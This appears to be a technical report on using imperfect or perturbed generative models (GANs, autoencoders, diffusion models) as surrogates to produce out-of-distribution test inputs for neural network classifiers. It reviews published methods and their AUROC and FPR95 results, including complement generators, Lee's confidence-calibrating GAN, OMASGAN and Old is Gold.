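# Generating out-of-distribution test inputs for neural networks with surrogate models

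## Why test inputs are generated from flawed models

A trained neural network accepts any input of the right shape. A classifier built for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels computes an answer for every array of 3,072 numbers, whether the array is a photograph of a truck or television static. Engineers who want to know how the network handles inputs unlike its training examples need a supply of such inputs. One way to get them is to build a second model that imperfectly imitates the training data or the network itself, and use its errors to produce test inputs.

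The network under test is the trained network whose behaviour the engineers examine. Its operating conditions are the range of inputs they trained it for and mean to use it on. *Confidence‐driven weighted retraining for predicting safety‐critical failures in autonomous driving systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2021) gives an example from a driving simulator. A network trained to copy a human driver stays on the track through a right-hand bend at 30 miles per hour in sunshine, but runs off it at the same bend and speed in rain, which its training data lacked.

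### In-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs

An in-distribution input could plausibly have come from the source of the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that this source would rarely or never produce. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, formally defines one source as OOD relative to another if, for every share $\delta$ between 0 and 1, some region of the input space holds more than $\delta$ of the first source's probability and none of the second's. Photographs of cars meet this condition relative to a dataset of labelled animals. The condition is strict and applies to whole sources. A source that mixes anomalies with ordinary inputs fails it. An imperfect generator is usually such a mixture, so the looser definition above is more useful for single inputs.

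Researchers disagree on whether familiar things in unfamiliar conditions count as out-of-distribution (OOD). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates semantic shift, where new categories appear, from covariate shift, where the categories stay the same but something else changes, such as the time of day. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still the right answer. Stocco and Tonella count a rainy road as an anomaly, though it is still a road. If OOD means rare in the training data, a rainy road is OOD for a network trained only in sunshine.

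Near OOD inputs have more in common with the training data than far OOD inputs do. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. For this dataset, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other objects as near OOD inputs and images of digits, textures and scenes as far OOD inputs.

### Why a classifier always returns a class

A classifier with $K$ classes computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and then turns the scores into numbers that behave like probabilities. The usual conversion is the softmax:

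$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

Every $p_k$ is positive and they sum to 1. The formula does not include a "none of these" option, so it divides all the probability among the known classes even if the input is meaningless. Softmax confidence is the largest $p_k$. Because of the exponential, modest differences in score become large differences in confidence. For example, with three classes, scores of 2, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 79%, and scores of 4, 0 and 0 give 96%.

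In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise and letters from printed typefaces to a classifier trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. The classifier's average confidence was 91% on the noise and 92% on the letters.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a version of this for networks made of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, on each. If an input $x$ is scaled up to $\alpha x$, then beyond some $\alpha$ it stays inside one region, where each class score changes linearly with $\alpha$. For almost every direction of $x$, unless two classes have identical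 coefficients, the gaps between the scores keep growing and the softmax pushes the confidence towards 1. Hein and colleagues point out that the result does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, object to adding a "none" class as a fix. They argue that nobody can say what the class should contain (all other arrays of pixels, or all other photographs?), that no finite sample captures its variety, and that a model able to represent it would have to be far more complex. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) does add an extra class, in a form that provably prevents arbitrarily high confidence on inputs far from the training data. That guarantee is of little help for an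 input only slightly outside the operating conditions, so engineers still have to run the network on it and check the output.

### AUROC and FPR95

Noise can be easy to detect even when a classifier is highly confident on it. The digit classifier was 91% confident on random noise but even more confident on most real digits, so a detector that flags low confidence can separate the two fairly well. The detector gives each input an anomaly score, here the negative of the softmax confidence, and flags inputs whose score exceeds a threshold.

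AUROC measures the separation without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random in-distribution input. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% for the digit classifier against random noise.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still have a poor FPR95. For example, if the anomaly scores of both groups follow normal distributions of equal width and the AUROC is 90%, the detector accepts about 43% of OOD inputs at that threshold.

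Some authors define FPR95 the other way round. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) fixes the threshold where the detector catches 95% of anomalies and counts the ordinary inputs it flags by mistake. The two versions agree when the scores of both groups follow symmetric distributions of the same shape and spread, as in the example above. In other cases they can differ a good deal, so anyone comparing figures from different papers needs to check which definition each paper uses.

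Both metrics also depend on which anomalies the tester chooses. The same digit classifier had an AUROC of 85% against typeface letters and 99% against uniform random noise.

### The usual sources of OOD inputs

Most testers take their OOD inputs from another dataset. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel reused existing datasets because earlier work on anomalies had often relied on poor or proprietary ones. The images are real and free, but there may be too few of them, or none. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) notes that real OOD data can be rare, specific to one domain or expensive to collect.

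A borrowed dataset may also contain classes it is supposed to lack. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Of the images they could judge, 59.5% in Places, 57.0% in Species and 4.9% in OpenImage-O showed an object from a known class. Such contamination penalises good networks. In one example, a strong classifier correctly recognised oranges in the background of a photograph of a flying fox, and the evaluation counted this as an error. Their replacement dataset, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and it took a great deal of labour because they checked every image by eye.

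Other datasets are often too easy as well. Stocco and Tonella note that if city streets are treated as normal and motorways as anomalous, telling them apart is trivial. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives a reason to be wary of good results on such easy datasets. It reports that detectors meant to find new categories rely heavily on changes of style, so they do well on far OOD images and much worse on near ones.

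One way to get harder cases is to hide some of the known classes. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) treats one to five of CIFAR-10's ten classes as unknown, choosing them at random ten times for each number, which makes 50 splits for tuning a detector. This method doesn't directly test a finished network, because it requires a different network trained without the hidden classes.

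Random noise is unlimited in supply and clearly OOD. It is usually easy to detect, with an AUROC of 97% for a CIFAR-10 classifier in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments. But for their classifier on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, noise was harder to detect than photographs of scenes, with an AUROC of 88% compared with 91%. Bitterwolf and colleagues put together 17 simple synthetic tests, including plain black and plain white images, and found that several detectors that did well on photographs failed them. One combination of network and detector accepted every black, white and grey image as normal. Inputs like these are easy to generate and worth including in any test, but samples of one kind of noise are so alike that testing a thousand of them is close to repeating one test a thousand times.

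Corrupted images are made by adding blur, rain, noise or some other distortion to an in-distribution input, and they stay close to the original. The network should still recognise a lightly blurred dog, so we learn nothing about its OOD behaviour from a correct answer. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) lists lack of realism among the limits of such manipulation. Adversarial examples are even closer to the original. *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes these inputs, which an attacker designs to make a particular network err, from unintentional anomalies, which arise without regard to any network.

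Testers would like many inputs that keep part of the data's structure and get another part wrong by an amount they can adjust. None of these sources offers this.

### Surrogate models and their two roles

In engineering, a surrogate model is a fast approximation of something slow to run, such as a simulation of airflow over a wing. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) describes surrogates of this kind in software testing, where they predict a test's outcome so that the tester need not run the system every time. Error is a drawback there, so the method runs the real system whenever the predicted range covers both a pass and a fail. The methods in this report instead use the surrogate's errors to generate test inputs.

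A surrogate that stands in for the training data is a generator, a model that turns random numbers or an existing input into a new input, such as an image. A perfect generator would produce only in-distribution inputs, but a flawed one also produces inputs that the data source would not. These can serve as pseudo-anomalies, generated substitutes for real anomalies. An imperfect surrogate is flawed because of its training, for instance because the builder stopped early. A perturbed surrogate is trained properly, but the builder then alters its weights, its internal activations, or the label or text that steers it.

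A surrogate can also stand in for the network under test, taking the same inputs and returning the same kind of output. Its errors then show up as disagreements with that network. *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (2020) describes a tool, DAEGEN, that searches for an input on which the two networks differ as much as possible while the input stays as close as possible to a given original. In its driving example, one network steers almost straight ahead and the other turns right on nearly the same image, so at least one of them must be wrong. The disagreement doesn't establish whether the image is OOD, because two networks can also disagree about an ordinary input.

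### How the common generators work

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives real and generated images and outputs a number between 0 and 1, high for "real". Training adjusts both on the same quantity,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

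which $D$ should make large and $G$ small. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x))$, where the two densities describe how often the data and the generator produce $x$. If they match everywhere, that output is one half for every image and the generator has nothing left to gain. Real training often stops short of this point. A common failure is mode collapse, in which a GAN trained on all ten digits produces, say, only zeros.

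An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an input into a much shorter list of numbers called a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from the code. Training minimises the difference between the original and rebuilt images, commonly measured as the mean squared error over the pixels. Because the code is short, the autoencoder keeps patterns that recur in the training data and loses others. Stocco and Tonella use the reconstruction error as an anomaly score for driving scenes. The decoder can also generate new images from codes that were not produced by encoding real images. With a plain autoencoder, it is hard to tell which codes will decode to sensible images. A variational autoencoder adds a term to the training objective that keeps the codes close to a known distribution, usually a normal one, so suitable codes can be drawn at random from that distribution.

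A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise. During training, a fixed procedure mixes a real image $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ in varying proportions,

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

with $a_t$ falling from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, and the network learns to estimate $\varepsilon$ from $x_t$ and $t$. Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise, subtracts part of the estimated noise, and repeats this over many steps until an image remains. Most current models also take a class label or a written description as an input, called the conditioning, which steers each step towards the requested content. The many steps give a tester many places to interfere.

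### A surrogate with the wrong spread

Suppose each input is a single number instead of an image, and the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The surrogate is also normal and has the right mean, but its standard deviation is 3. If a value counts as anomalous when it lies more than 3 from the mean, only 0.27% of the data are anomalous, compared with about 31.7% of the surrogate's samples, because a distance of 3 is just one standard deviation for the surrogate. Collecting 1,000 anomalies therefore takes about 3,150 draws from the surrogate and about 370,000 from the data.

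The other 68.3% of the surrogate's samples fall where nearly all the data lie, and nothing about them shows that they came from a faulty model. A tester who treats every sample as an anomaly will therefore mislabel about two in three. In this example, the tester can avoid the error by discarding every sample within 3 of the mean. This is easy only because the density of the data is known, and the density of photographs is never known.

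A worse surrogate produces more anomalies, but they lie further out. With a standard deviation of 10, about 76% of the samples lie beyond 3, but only 28% of those lie between 3 and 6. With a standard deviation of 3, 86% of the samples beyond 3 lie in that range. The size of the fault therefore sets the balance between near and far OOD. Its direction also matters, because a surrogate with a standard deviation of one third is off by the same factor as one with a standard deviation of 3 but produces practically no anomalies. Similarly, the GAN that draws only zeros produces a badly wrong set of outputs even though each one is an acceptable digit.

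The overlap shrinks if the surrogate is wrong about many independent quantities at once. If each data point consists of ten such numbers instead of one, and the surrogate has the same fault in each, about 98% of its samples fall outside a sphere centered on the mean that holds 99.73% of the data. An image generator is somewhere between these cases, since it gets many features of an image right and some wrong. Finding out how many of its outputs are anomalous requires inspection or measurement.

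### Training on generated inputs and testing with them

Much of the work on generated outliers has aimed at training detectors. *What Information Matters? (2026)*, for example, lists methods that use GANs and, more recently, diffusion models to synthesise outliers for OOD detection. Detectors are trained the same way whether the outliers are generated or real. Hendrycks and colleagues used real outliers in a method they called Outlier Exposure. They fine-tuned a classifier on its normal training loss plus a second loss, which is smallest when the classifier assigns equal probability to every class for an outlier. For CIFAR-10, this raised the average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% on anomalies not used in training.

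The tester runs the generated inputs through the trained network without changing its weights, and records the outputs. The purpose is to learn how the network already behaves, so it must not have trained on the answers to those inputs.

Shafaei and colleagues trained a simple binary classifier to distinguish a source dataset from one set of outliers. It was almost perfect on those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset, where guessing would give 50%, because it had learned to separate only the first two. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues require that training and test outliers share no categories. An earlier version of their benchmark had let them overlap, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

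The danger is, if anything, greater with generated inputs. Images from one generator tend to share small regularities, such as a faint repeating pattern left by the layers that enlarge the image, and a network can learn to flag the regularity and ignore the content. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a similar problem when they used noise-distorted photographs as training outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new OOD examples no better than before. New samples from the same generator carry the same pattern, so a network trained on that generator's outputs needs to be tested on images from a different generator or on real anomalies. Even then, the result is meaningful only if the inputs really are anomalous and the tester has a sound way to measure the response.

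## Generators trained to miss the data

An ordinary GAN is trained to match its data, so it produces anomalies only by accident. From 2017 onwards, several groups changed the training goal to reward outputs near the training data but outside its distribution. In each method, the generator is a surrogate for the training data. The groups used its outputs to train classifiers or anomaly detectors, not to test finished networks.

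### The complement generator

The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, where a classifier learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. A GAN can help if its discriminator sorts images into $K+1$ classes, the $K$ real ones plus one for generated images. *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2017) explains the surprising finding that GANs helped less when they generated better images.

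A perfect generator adds nothing to the classifier's training. Its images look exactly like real ones, so the best discriminator gives "generated" a probability of one half for every image. The other half is divided among the $K$ real classes, and the unlabelled and generated images do not constrain how. Any classifier that fits the labelled examples can therefore reach the best value of the full training objective, however badly it does on other images.

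A complement generator fills the gaps between the classes instead. Dai and colleagues define it in feature space, the space of the numbers $f(x)$ that the network computes just before its class scores. Let $F_k$ be the region where the features of class $k$ are denser than some threshold, and let $\mathcal{B}$ be a convex region that encloses every $F_k$. (A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The complement generator produces everything else in $\mathcal{B}$:

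$$F_G = \mathcal{B} \setminus \bigcup_{k=1}^{K} F_k$$

Generated points in the gaps between classes can keep the discriminator from confusing one class with another. Each class score is a linear function of the features, and the score for "generated" is always zero, so a well-trained discriminator gives every real point at least one positive class score and gives points in the gaps none. If it mistook a cat for a dog, the dog score would be positive at that cat and at any labelled dog. Because the score is linear, it would also be positive all along the line between them. But that line crosses a gap, where no class score is positive, so a well-trained discriminator cannot make this mistake. The argument assumes that the class regions are separate, that each contains a labelled example, and that the generated points fill the gaps completely.

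To approximate such a generator, Dai and colleagues minimise three terms:

$$-\mathcal{H}(p_G) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}\big[\log p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[p(x)>\epsilon]\big] + \big\lVert \bar f_{\text{gen}} - \bar f_{\text{real}}\big\rVert^2$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ rewards variety. The middle term penalises only images whose density $p(x)$ under the real data exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The last term, feature matching, keeps the average features of generated images, $\bar f_{\text{gen}}$, close to those of the unlabelled real images, $\bar f_{\text{real}}$, so that the generator's output stays near the real data. A GAN can't supply $p(x)$, so it is estimated with PixelCNN++, a model that predicts each pixel from earlier ones and so assigns a probability to a whole image. PixelCNN++ was trained beforehand and frozen, and $\epsilon$ was set at the 10th percentile of the real images' log probabilities.

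The full method beat feature matching alone on all three datasets. With 1,000 labels on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the error rate fell from 6.83% to 4.25%. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, it fell from 16.14% to 14.41%. The density term contributed little to these gains. The best model used it only on MNIST, where it cut the average number of errors from 85.0 to 79.5, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of either figure. GANs of that period already missed the data without the term. On SVHN, even the most probable image generated without it had a log probability of −5,809, below the threshold of −5,622, so the term had nothing to penalise. The authors expected the same on CIFAR-10 and did not train a density model for it.

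Density is also an unreliable guide to what is anomalous. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (Friedman and Weiss, 2024) cites earlier evidence that many kinds of generative model assign higher likelihood to images from outside the training distribution than to the training images. A generator that avoids high-density regions may therefore also avoid some anomalies.

### Lee's objective, term by term

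Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, applied a similar idea to OOD detection. They considered a density model too expensive and used the classifier in its place. For a fixed classifier, their generator and discriminator play this game:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}[c(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

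Here $c(x)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the classifier's output, which works out as

$$c(x) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x).$$

The term is zero when every class gets the same probability. With ten classes, a confidence of 55% gives 0.45 and a confidence of 91% gives 1.85, if the other nine classes share the remainder equally. Minimising this term pushes the generator towards images the classifier is unsure about. The other two terms are the ordinary GAN objective, which pulls the generator back towards the data. Lee and colleagues expect the balance between them to produce images at the low-density edge of the data.

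The weight $\beta$ sets the balance. At $\beta = 0$ this is an ordinary GAN, whose ideal output matches the data. For larger values, calculus gives the best possible generator against an ideal discriminator:

$$p_G(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{e^{\beta c(x)-\lambda}-1}$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the total probability at 1. It starts at $-\log 2$ and rises with $\beta$. While $\beta$ is small, the generator still draws in-distribution images but favours ambiguous ones, such as a 4 that resembles a 9. If the classifier's output is uniform on some inputs outside the data, $\lambda$ cannot rise above zero. Once $\lambda$ reaches zero, raising $\beta$ further leaves some probability that the formula does not account for, and the generator places it on those inputs.

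A generator trained this way can produce inputs anywhere outside the data. An ideal discriminator gives the same score to an input just outside the data and to random noise, so the GAN term is the same for both. Lee and colleagues' argument that the GAN term is high for samples far from the data holds only if the discriminator is imperfect and scores inputs near the data as more likely to be real.

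The classifier term can substitute for density only if the classifier is already unsure away from the data, and ordinary classifiers often aren't. Lee and colleagues therefore train the classifier along with the generator. Each round updates the discriminator, then the generator, then the classifier, whose loss now includes $\beta c(x)$ on the generated images. Hendrycks and colleagues later applied the same penalty to real outliers. Lee and colleagues claim that the procedure must converge because every step lowers the objective, but the discriminator's step raises it, so this argument does not establish convergence.

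A small experiment shows why they wanted outliers close to the data. They drew 100 outliers from a square 100 units wide around two clusters of points, and the classifier stayed overconfident near the clusters. When they drew the same number from a square 40 units wide, the classifier was confident only on the clusters.

### What the detection figures show

Lee and colleagues trained a 13-layer VGG network on SVHN and another on CIFAR-10. Each network's OOD images came from the other dataset, TinyImageNet (objects in 200 classes) and LSUN (scenes). The detector used softmax confidence. They report the share of OOD images caught, which the table converts to FPR95.

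| Training data | OOD data | FPR95, ordinary training | FPR95, with Lee's GAN | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, with Lee's GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52.6% | 9.9% | 62.6% | 97.6% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 51.0% | 1.0% | 64.6% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 53.7% | 1.1% | 61.8% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.3% | 74.6% | 46.6% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 86.4% | 65.0% | 39.6% | 72.0% |
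| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 86.0% | 60.9% | 40.7% | 75.1% |

Classification accuracy barely changed. The improvement on SVHN is large, but the CIFAR-10 detector still accepted most of the anomalies.

Real outliers did worse in one comparison. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with SVHN images as outliers caught 99.8% of new SVHN images but only 10.5% of LSUN images, compared with 14.0% after ordinary training. Lee and colleagues also tried samples from an unmodified GAN, which they expected to produce a few images near the boundary of the data by mistake. These samples often improved detection, but the modified GAN did better in every case.

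Some of the baselines look weak, since an AUROC of about 40% is worse than guessing. On the three SVHN comparisons, AlexNet, an older network, reached 88.0% to 89.8% with ordinary training, so much of the AUROC gain in the table's first three rows may come from the weak baseline. Lee and colleagues also tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and reported the best test result. The generator learned only from in-distribution images, but this tuning used examples of the anomalies the method was meant to detect.

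### Covering the whole boundary

Lee and colleagues demonstrated their GAN on two clusters of points in the plane, and its samples traced the edge of the data. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* that the classifier in this demonstration had already trained on outliers drawn from a small box around the clusters, which the appendix to Lee and colleagues' paper confirms. The classifier could therefore guide the generator to outliers it had already trained on, and these would not be available in practice.

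Without that head start, and after much tuning, the generator in Vernekar and colleagues' experiment produced points near the clusters but along only part of the edge. The researchers suspect that the objective does not require the generator to cover the whole edge. The formula for the ideal generator supports this explanation, since the generator can concentrate any probability it places outside the data in a single spot without doing worse on the objective.

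Even with good coverage, a classifier can be overconfident far from the data. Vernekar and colleagues placed outliers by hand close to two clusters and trained a classifier to be unsure on them. It was still highly confident at many points farther out, much as Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks predicts. Adding a "reject" class for the outliers fixed this in the two-dimensional example, though Vernekar and colleagues do not guarantee that it always will. Lee and colleagues had earlier found the opposite on photographs. Their CIFAR-10 classifier, with an extra class trained on SVHN images as outliers, detected none of the LSUN images as outliers. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that an extra class fails when its training outliers follow the boundary of the data poorly.

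Their remedy is in a second paper, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019). It replaces the GAN with a conditional variational autoencoder, which also takes the class label as an input, and makes outliers in two ways:

- **Stepping off the surface of plausible images.** The decoder's Jacobian is a matrix of how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes. Its columns give the directions in which an image can change and remain plausible. The method picks a random unit vector $v$ perpendicular to all of them and forms $\tilde{x} = x + \beta v$, with a step length $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to Lee's.) For MNIST, with 784 pixels and a code of 8 numbers, there are 776 such perpendicular directions.
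- **Moving to the edge of a class.** For each class, the method finds the distance from the average code that takes in 95% of the training images. It then draws codes at exactly that distance and decodes them.

A classifier with a reject class, trained on both sets of outliers, had an FPR95 of 1.6% on MNIST when the anomalies were handwritten letters, compared with 31.0% for Lee's method and 28.0% for an ordinary classifier. When the known classes were the digits 0 to 4 and the anomalies were 5 to 9, it scored 23.0%, worse than Lee's 21.9% and the ordinary classifier's 18.2%. On the equivalent split of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it did better, scoring 19.7% against 55.8% for Lee's method and 73.5% for the ordinary classifier. The advantage on near OOD inputs is therefore inconsistent, and the paper covers only greyscale images.

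These outliers would make doubtful test inputs. A step of length 1 spread over 784 pixels changes a typical pixel by less than 4% of the brightness range, so the digit is only faintly speckled and the network should still recognise it. Images from the edge of a class may also be only slightly unusual, since 5% of the training images lie even farther out.

### OMASGAN and the estimated boundary

Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021), in *OMASGAN*, short for Out-of-Distribution Minimum Anomaly Score GAN, use two generators. They first train an ordinary GAN generator $G$ on the normal data. They then train a boundary generator $B$ to minimise

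$$-m(B,G) + \mu\,d(B,G) + \nu\,s(B).$$

The first term uses a statistical divergence $m$ to push the distribution of $B$ away from $G$'s. The distance $d$ from each sample of $B$ to the nearest sample of $G$ keeps $B$ close to $G$. The last term, $s$, compares the distances between random input vectors with the distances between the images they produce. It becomes large when different vectors give nearly the same image, so it discourages mode collapse and addresses the gap in coverage that Vernekar and colleagues found.

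Dionelis and colleagues then train a new generator to match the data while avoiding $B$'s samples. Finally, they train a detector to separate those samples from real and newly generated normal images.

They tested OMASGAN by treating one class at a time as the anomaly and the other nine as normal. The average AUROC was 85% on MNIST, at least 24 percentage points above the methods they compared it with, and 71% on CIFAR-10, at least 7 points above. The CIFAR-10 result varied by about 5 points with the random seed, so the 7-point margin is not very reliable. In an easier test with one normal class, OMASGAN did about as well on CIFAR-10 as GEOM, a method that learns to recognise flips, shifts and rotations and needs no generated anomalies.

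The evidence that $B$ finds the boundary is weaker than the detection results. Plots of synthetic data show its samples surrounding the clusters. Dionelis and colleagues prove that the loss has a minimum, but not that this minimum lies on the boundary. $B$ also learns the edge of $G$'s output, so it inherits any error in $G$.

### Aiming such a generator at a finished network

Freezing the network under test and training only Lee's generator against it would steer the search away from confident mistakes, which are the most important ones to find in testing. The classifier term would favour inputs on which the network already has low confidence, but low confidence is the desired response to an anomalous input.

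Reversing the term creates a different problem. Vernekar and colleagues mention a method by Sricharan and Srivastava in which the generator and the classifier swap goals, so the generator is trained to produce images that the classifier labels confidently. If the GAN term also keeps images close to the data, the easiest way to meet both goals is to produce an ordinary image that the network correctly recognises. The engineer then needs a separate check that the image is anomalous. OMASGAN's boundary generator avoids both problems because it doesn't use the network under test, but its outputs still need the same check.

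### What later work found about GAN-made outliers

These experiments used small images and networks that are now old, and later researchers mostly tried to avoid their weaknesses. *VOS* (2022) calls generating images with GANs "difficult to optimize" and instead samples outliers in the lower-dimensional feature space. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) repeats the objection. Feature outliers are convenient for training, but they are not images, so an engineer can use them to test only the network's last layers.

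Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* that a generator trained only on normal data often puts normal content into its supposed outliers, such as a recognisable horse when "horse" is a known class. The detector's FPR95 worsened as the share of such images in training grew. *ARES* (2025) makes the stronger claim that conventional generation-based methods produce outliers only within the in-distribution region.

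Zheng and colleagues' own method, ATOL, works despite the fault. It divides the generator's random inputs into two regions and treats the images from one as normal and those from the other as anomalous. It then trains the classifier to tell them apart while aligning its features for the "normal" generated images with those for real ones. Average FPR95 was 12 percentage points lower than with Vernekar and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 and 21 points lower on ImageNet. ATOL improves the classifier's training but doesn't make the generated images more anomalous, so it doesn't help a tester.

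Friedman and Weiss cast doubt on the assumption that a GAN's outputs lie measurably close to its training data. They took a modern generator trained on photographs of herons and searched for the input vector that best reproduced a given image. The generator reproduced many sports cars about as closely as herons, and plain single-colour images more closely, even though its own samples were realistic birds. They studied ordinary GANs, but the finding matters for OMASGAN, which uses distance to a GAN's samples to judge how close an image is to the data.

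Newer methods pursue the same goals with a diffusion model instead of a GAN. *GOOD* (2025) steers the diffusion model with a classifier, much as Lee's first term steered the GAN, and *BOOD* (2025) targets the classifier's decision boundaries. *Beyond Empirical Support* (2026) accepts only candidates with weak support in the training data and, unlike the GAN methods, also requires them to be meaningful and within what the generator can validly produce. It reports better robustness evaluation on images and time series, a use closer to testing than anything Lee's or Dai's groups attempted.

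## Generators taken before their training is finished

The complement and boundary generators needed a special training objective to produce samples outside the training distribution, but an ordinary generator does so early in its training. It first produces noise, then images with roughly the right colours and shapes, and later images that could pass for real. In the middle stage, its images resemble the training data in many ways but still contain obvious mistakes. An engineer can save the generator's weights at this stage and use it as an imperfect surrogate for the training data, with almost no extra work.

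Engineers often save a copy of the weights, called a snapshot, after every epoch, which is one pass through the training data. If the generated images move steadily closer to the data during training, an early snapshot gives far OOD images and a later one gives near OOD images. Choosing a snapshot is difficult without real anomalies to check it against. The research groups below all used the images to train anomaly detectors, and two also used some as test inputs.

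### An old snapshot as a source of bad copies

*Old is Gold* (Zaheer, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses a snapshot to repair an existing kind of detector. The detector's generator $G$ is an autoencoder trained to rebuild clean normal images from noisy copies. Its discriminator $D$ learns to tell real images from rebuilt ones. It outputs values near 0 for real images and near 1 for rebuilt ones, the reverse of the usual convention. The detector scores a new image $X$ by computing $D(G(X))$. Because the generator has trained only on normal images, it should rebuild an anomaly badly, and the discriminator should give the bad copy a high score.

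Using the discriminator to detect anomalies was unreliable. It is trained to separate real images from good copies, but detecting anomalies requires separating good copies from bad ones. The detector's AUROC rose and fell sharply from one epoch to the next, and without anomalies to test on, nobody could tell which epoch to keep.

Zaheer and colleagues therefore added a second phase of training. In the first phase they train both networks as usual for 20 to 30 epochs, and save the generator after the first epoch as $G_{\text{old}}$. In the second phase they freeze both versions of the generator and train only the discriminator, for 75 more steps, to separate good copies from bad. The good examples are real images and the current generator's copies of them. The bad examples are copies by $G_{\text{old}}$ and pseudo-anomalies, which they assemble in three steps:

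1. Rebuild two different training images, $X_i$ and $X_j$, with the old generator.
2. Average the two copies pixel by pixel, which gives $\bar{X} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(G_{\text{old}}(X_i) + G_{\text{old}}(X_j)\big)$.
3. Rebuild the average with the current generator, which gives $X_{\text{pseudo}} = G(\bar{X})$.

The averaged image can contain shadows and unusual shapes that neither network was trained on. The last step is needed because the finished discriminator receives only images that have passed through $G$, so it must be trained on $G$'s output for an anomaly rather than on the anomaly itself.

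The main experiment used UCSD Ped2, a set of surveillance videos of a pedestrian area. The 2,550 training frames show people walking, and the 2,010 test frames also contain bicycles, skateboards and vehicles. The detector cuts each frame into patches of 45 by 45 pixels and gives the frame the score of its most anomalous patch. The frame-level AUROC was 98.1%, compared with 92.9% for the same networks after the first phase alone and 97.8% for the best earlier method. Zaheer and colleagues also left out parts of the second phase:

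| Examples used in the second phase | AUROC on Ped2 |
|---|---|
| None (first phase only) | 92.9% |
| Current copies, old copies | 94.4% |
| Real images, current copies, old copies | 95.1% |
| Real images, current copies, pseudo-anomalies | 95.9% |
| Real images, current copies, old copies, averages without the third step | 88.5% |
| Real images, current copies, old copies, pseudo-anomalies | 98.1% |

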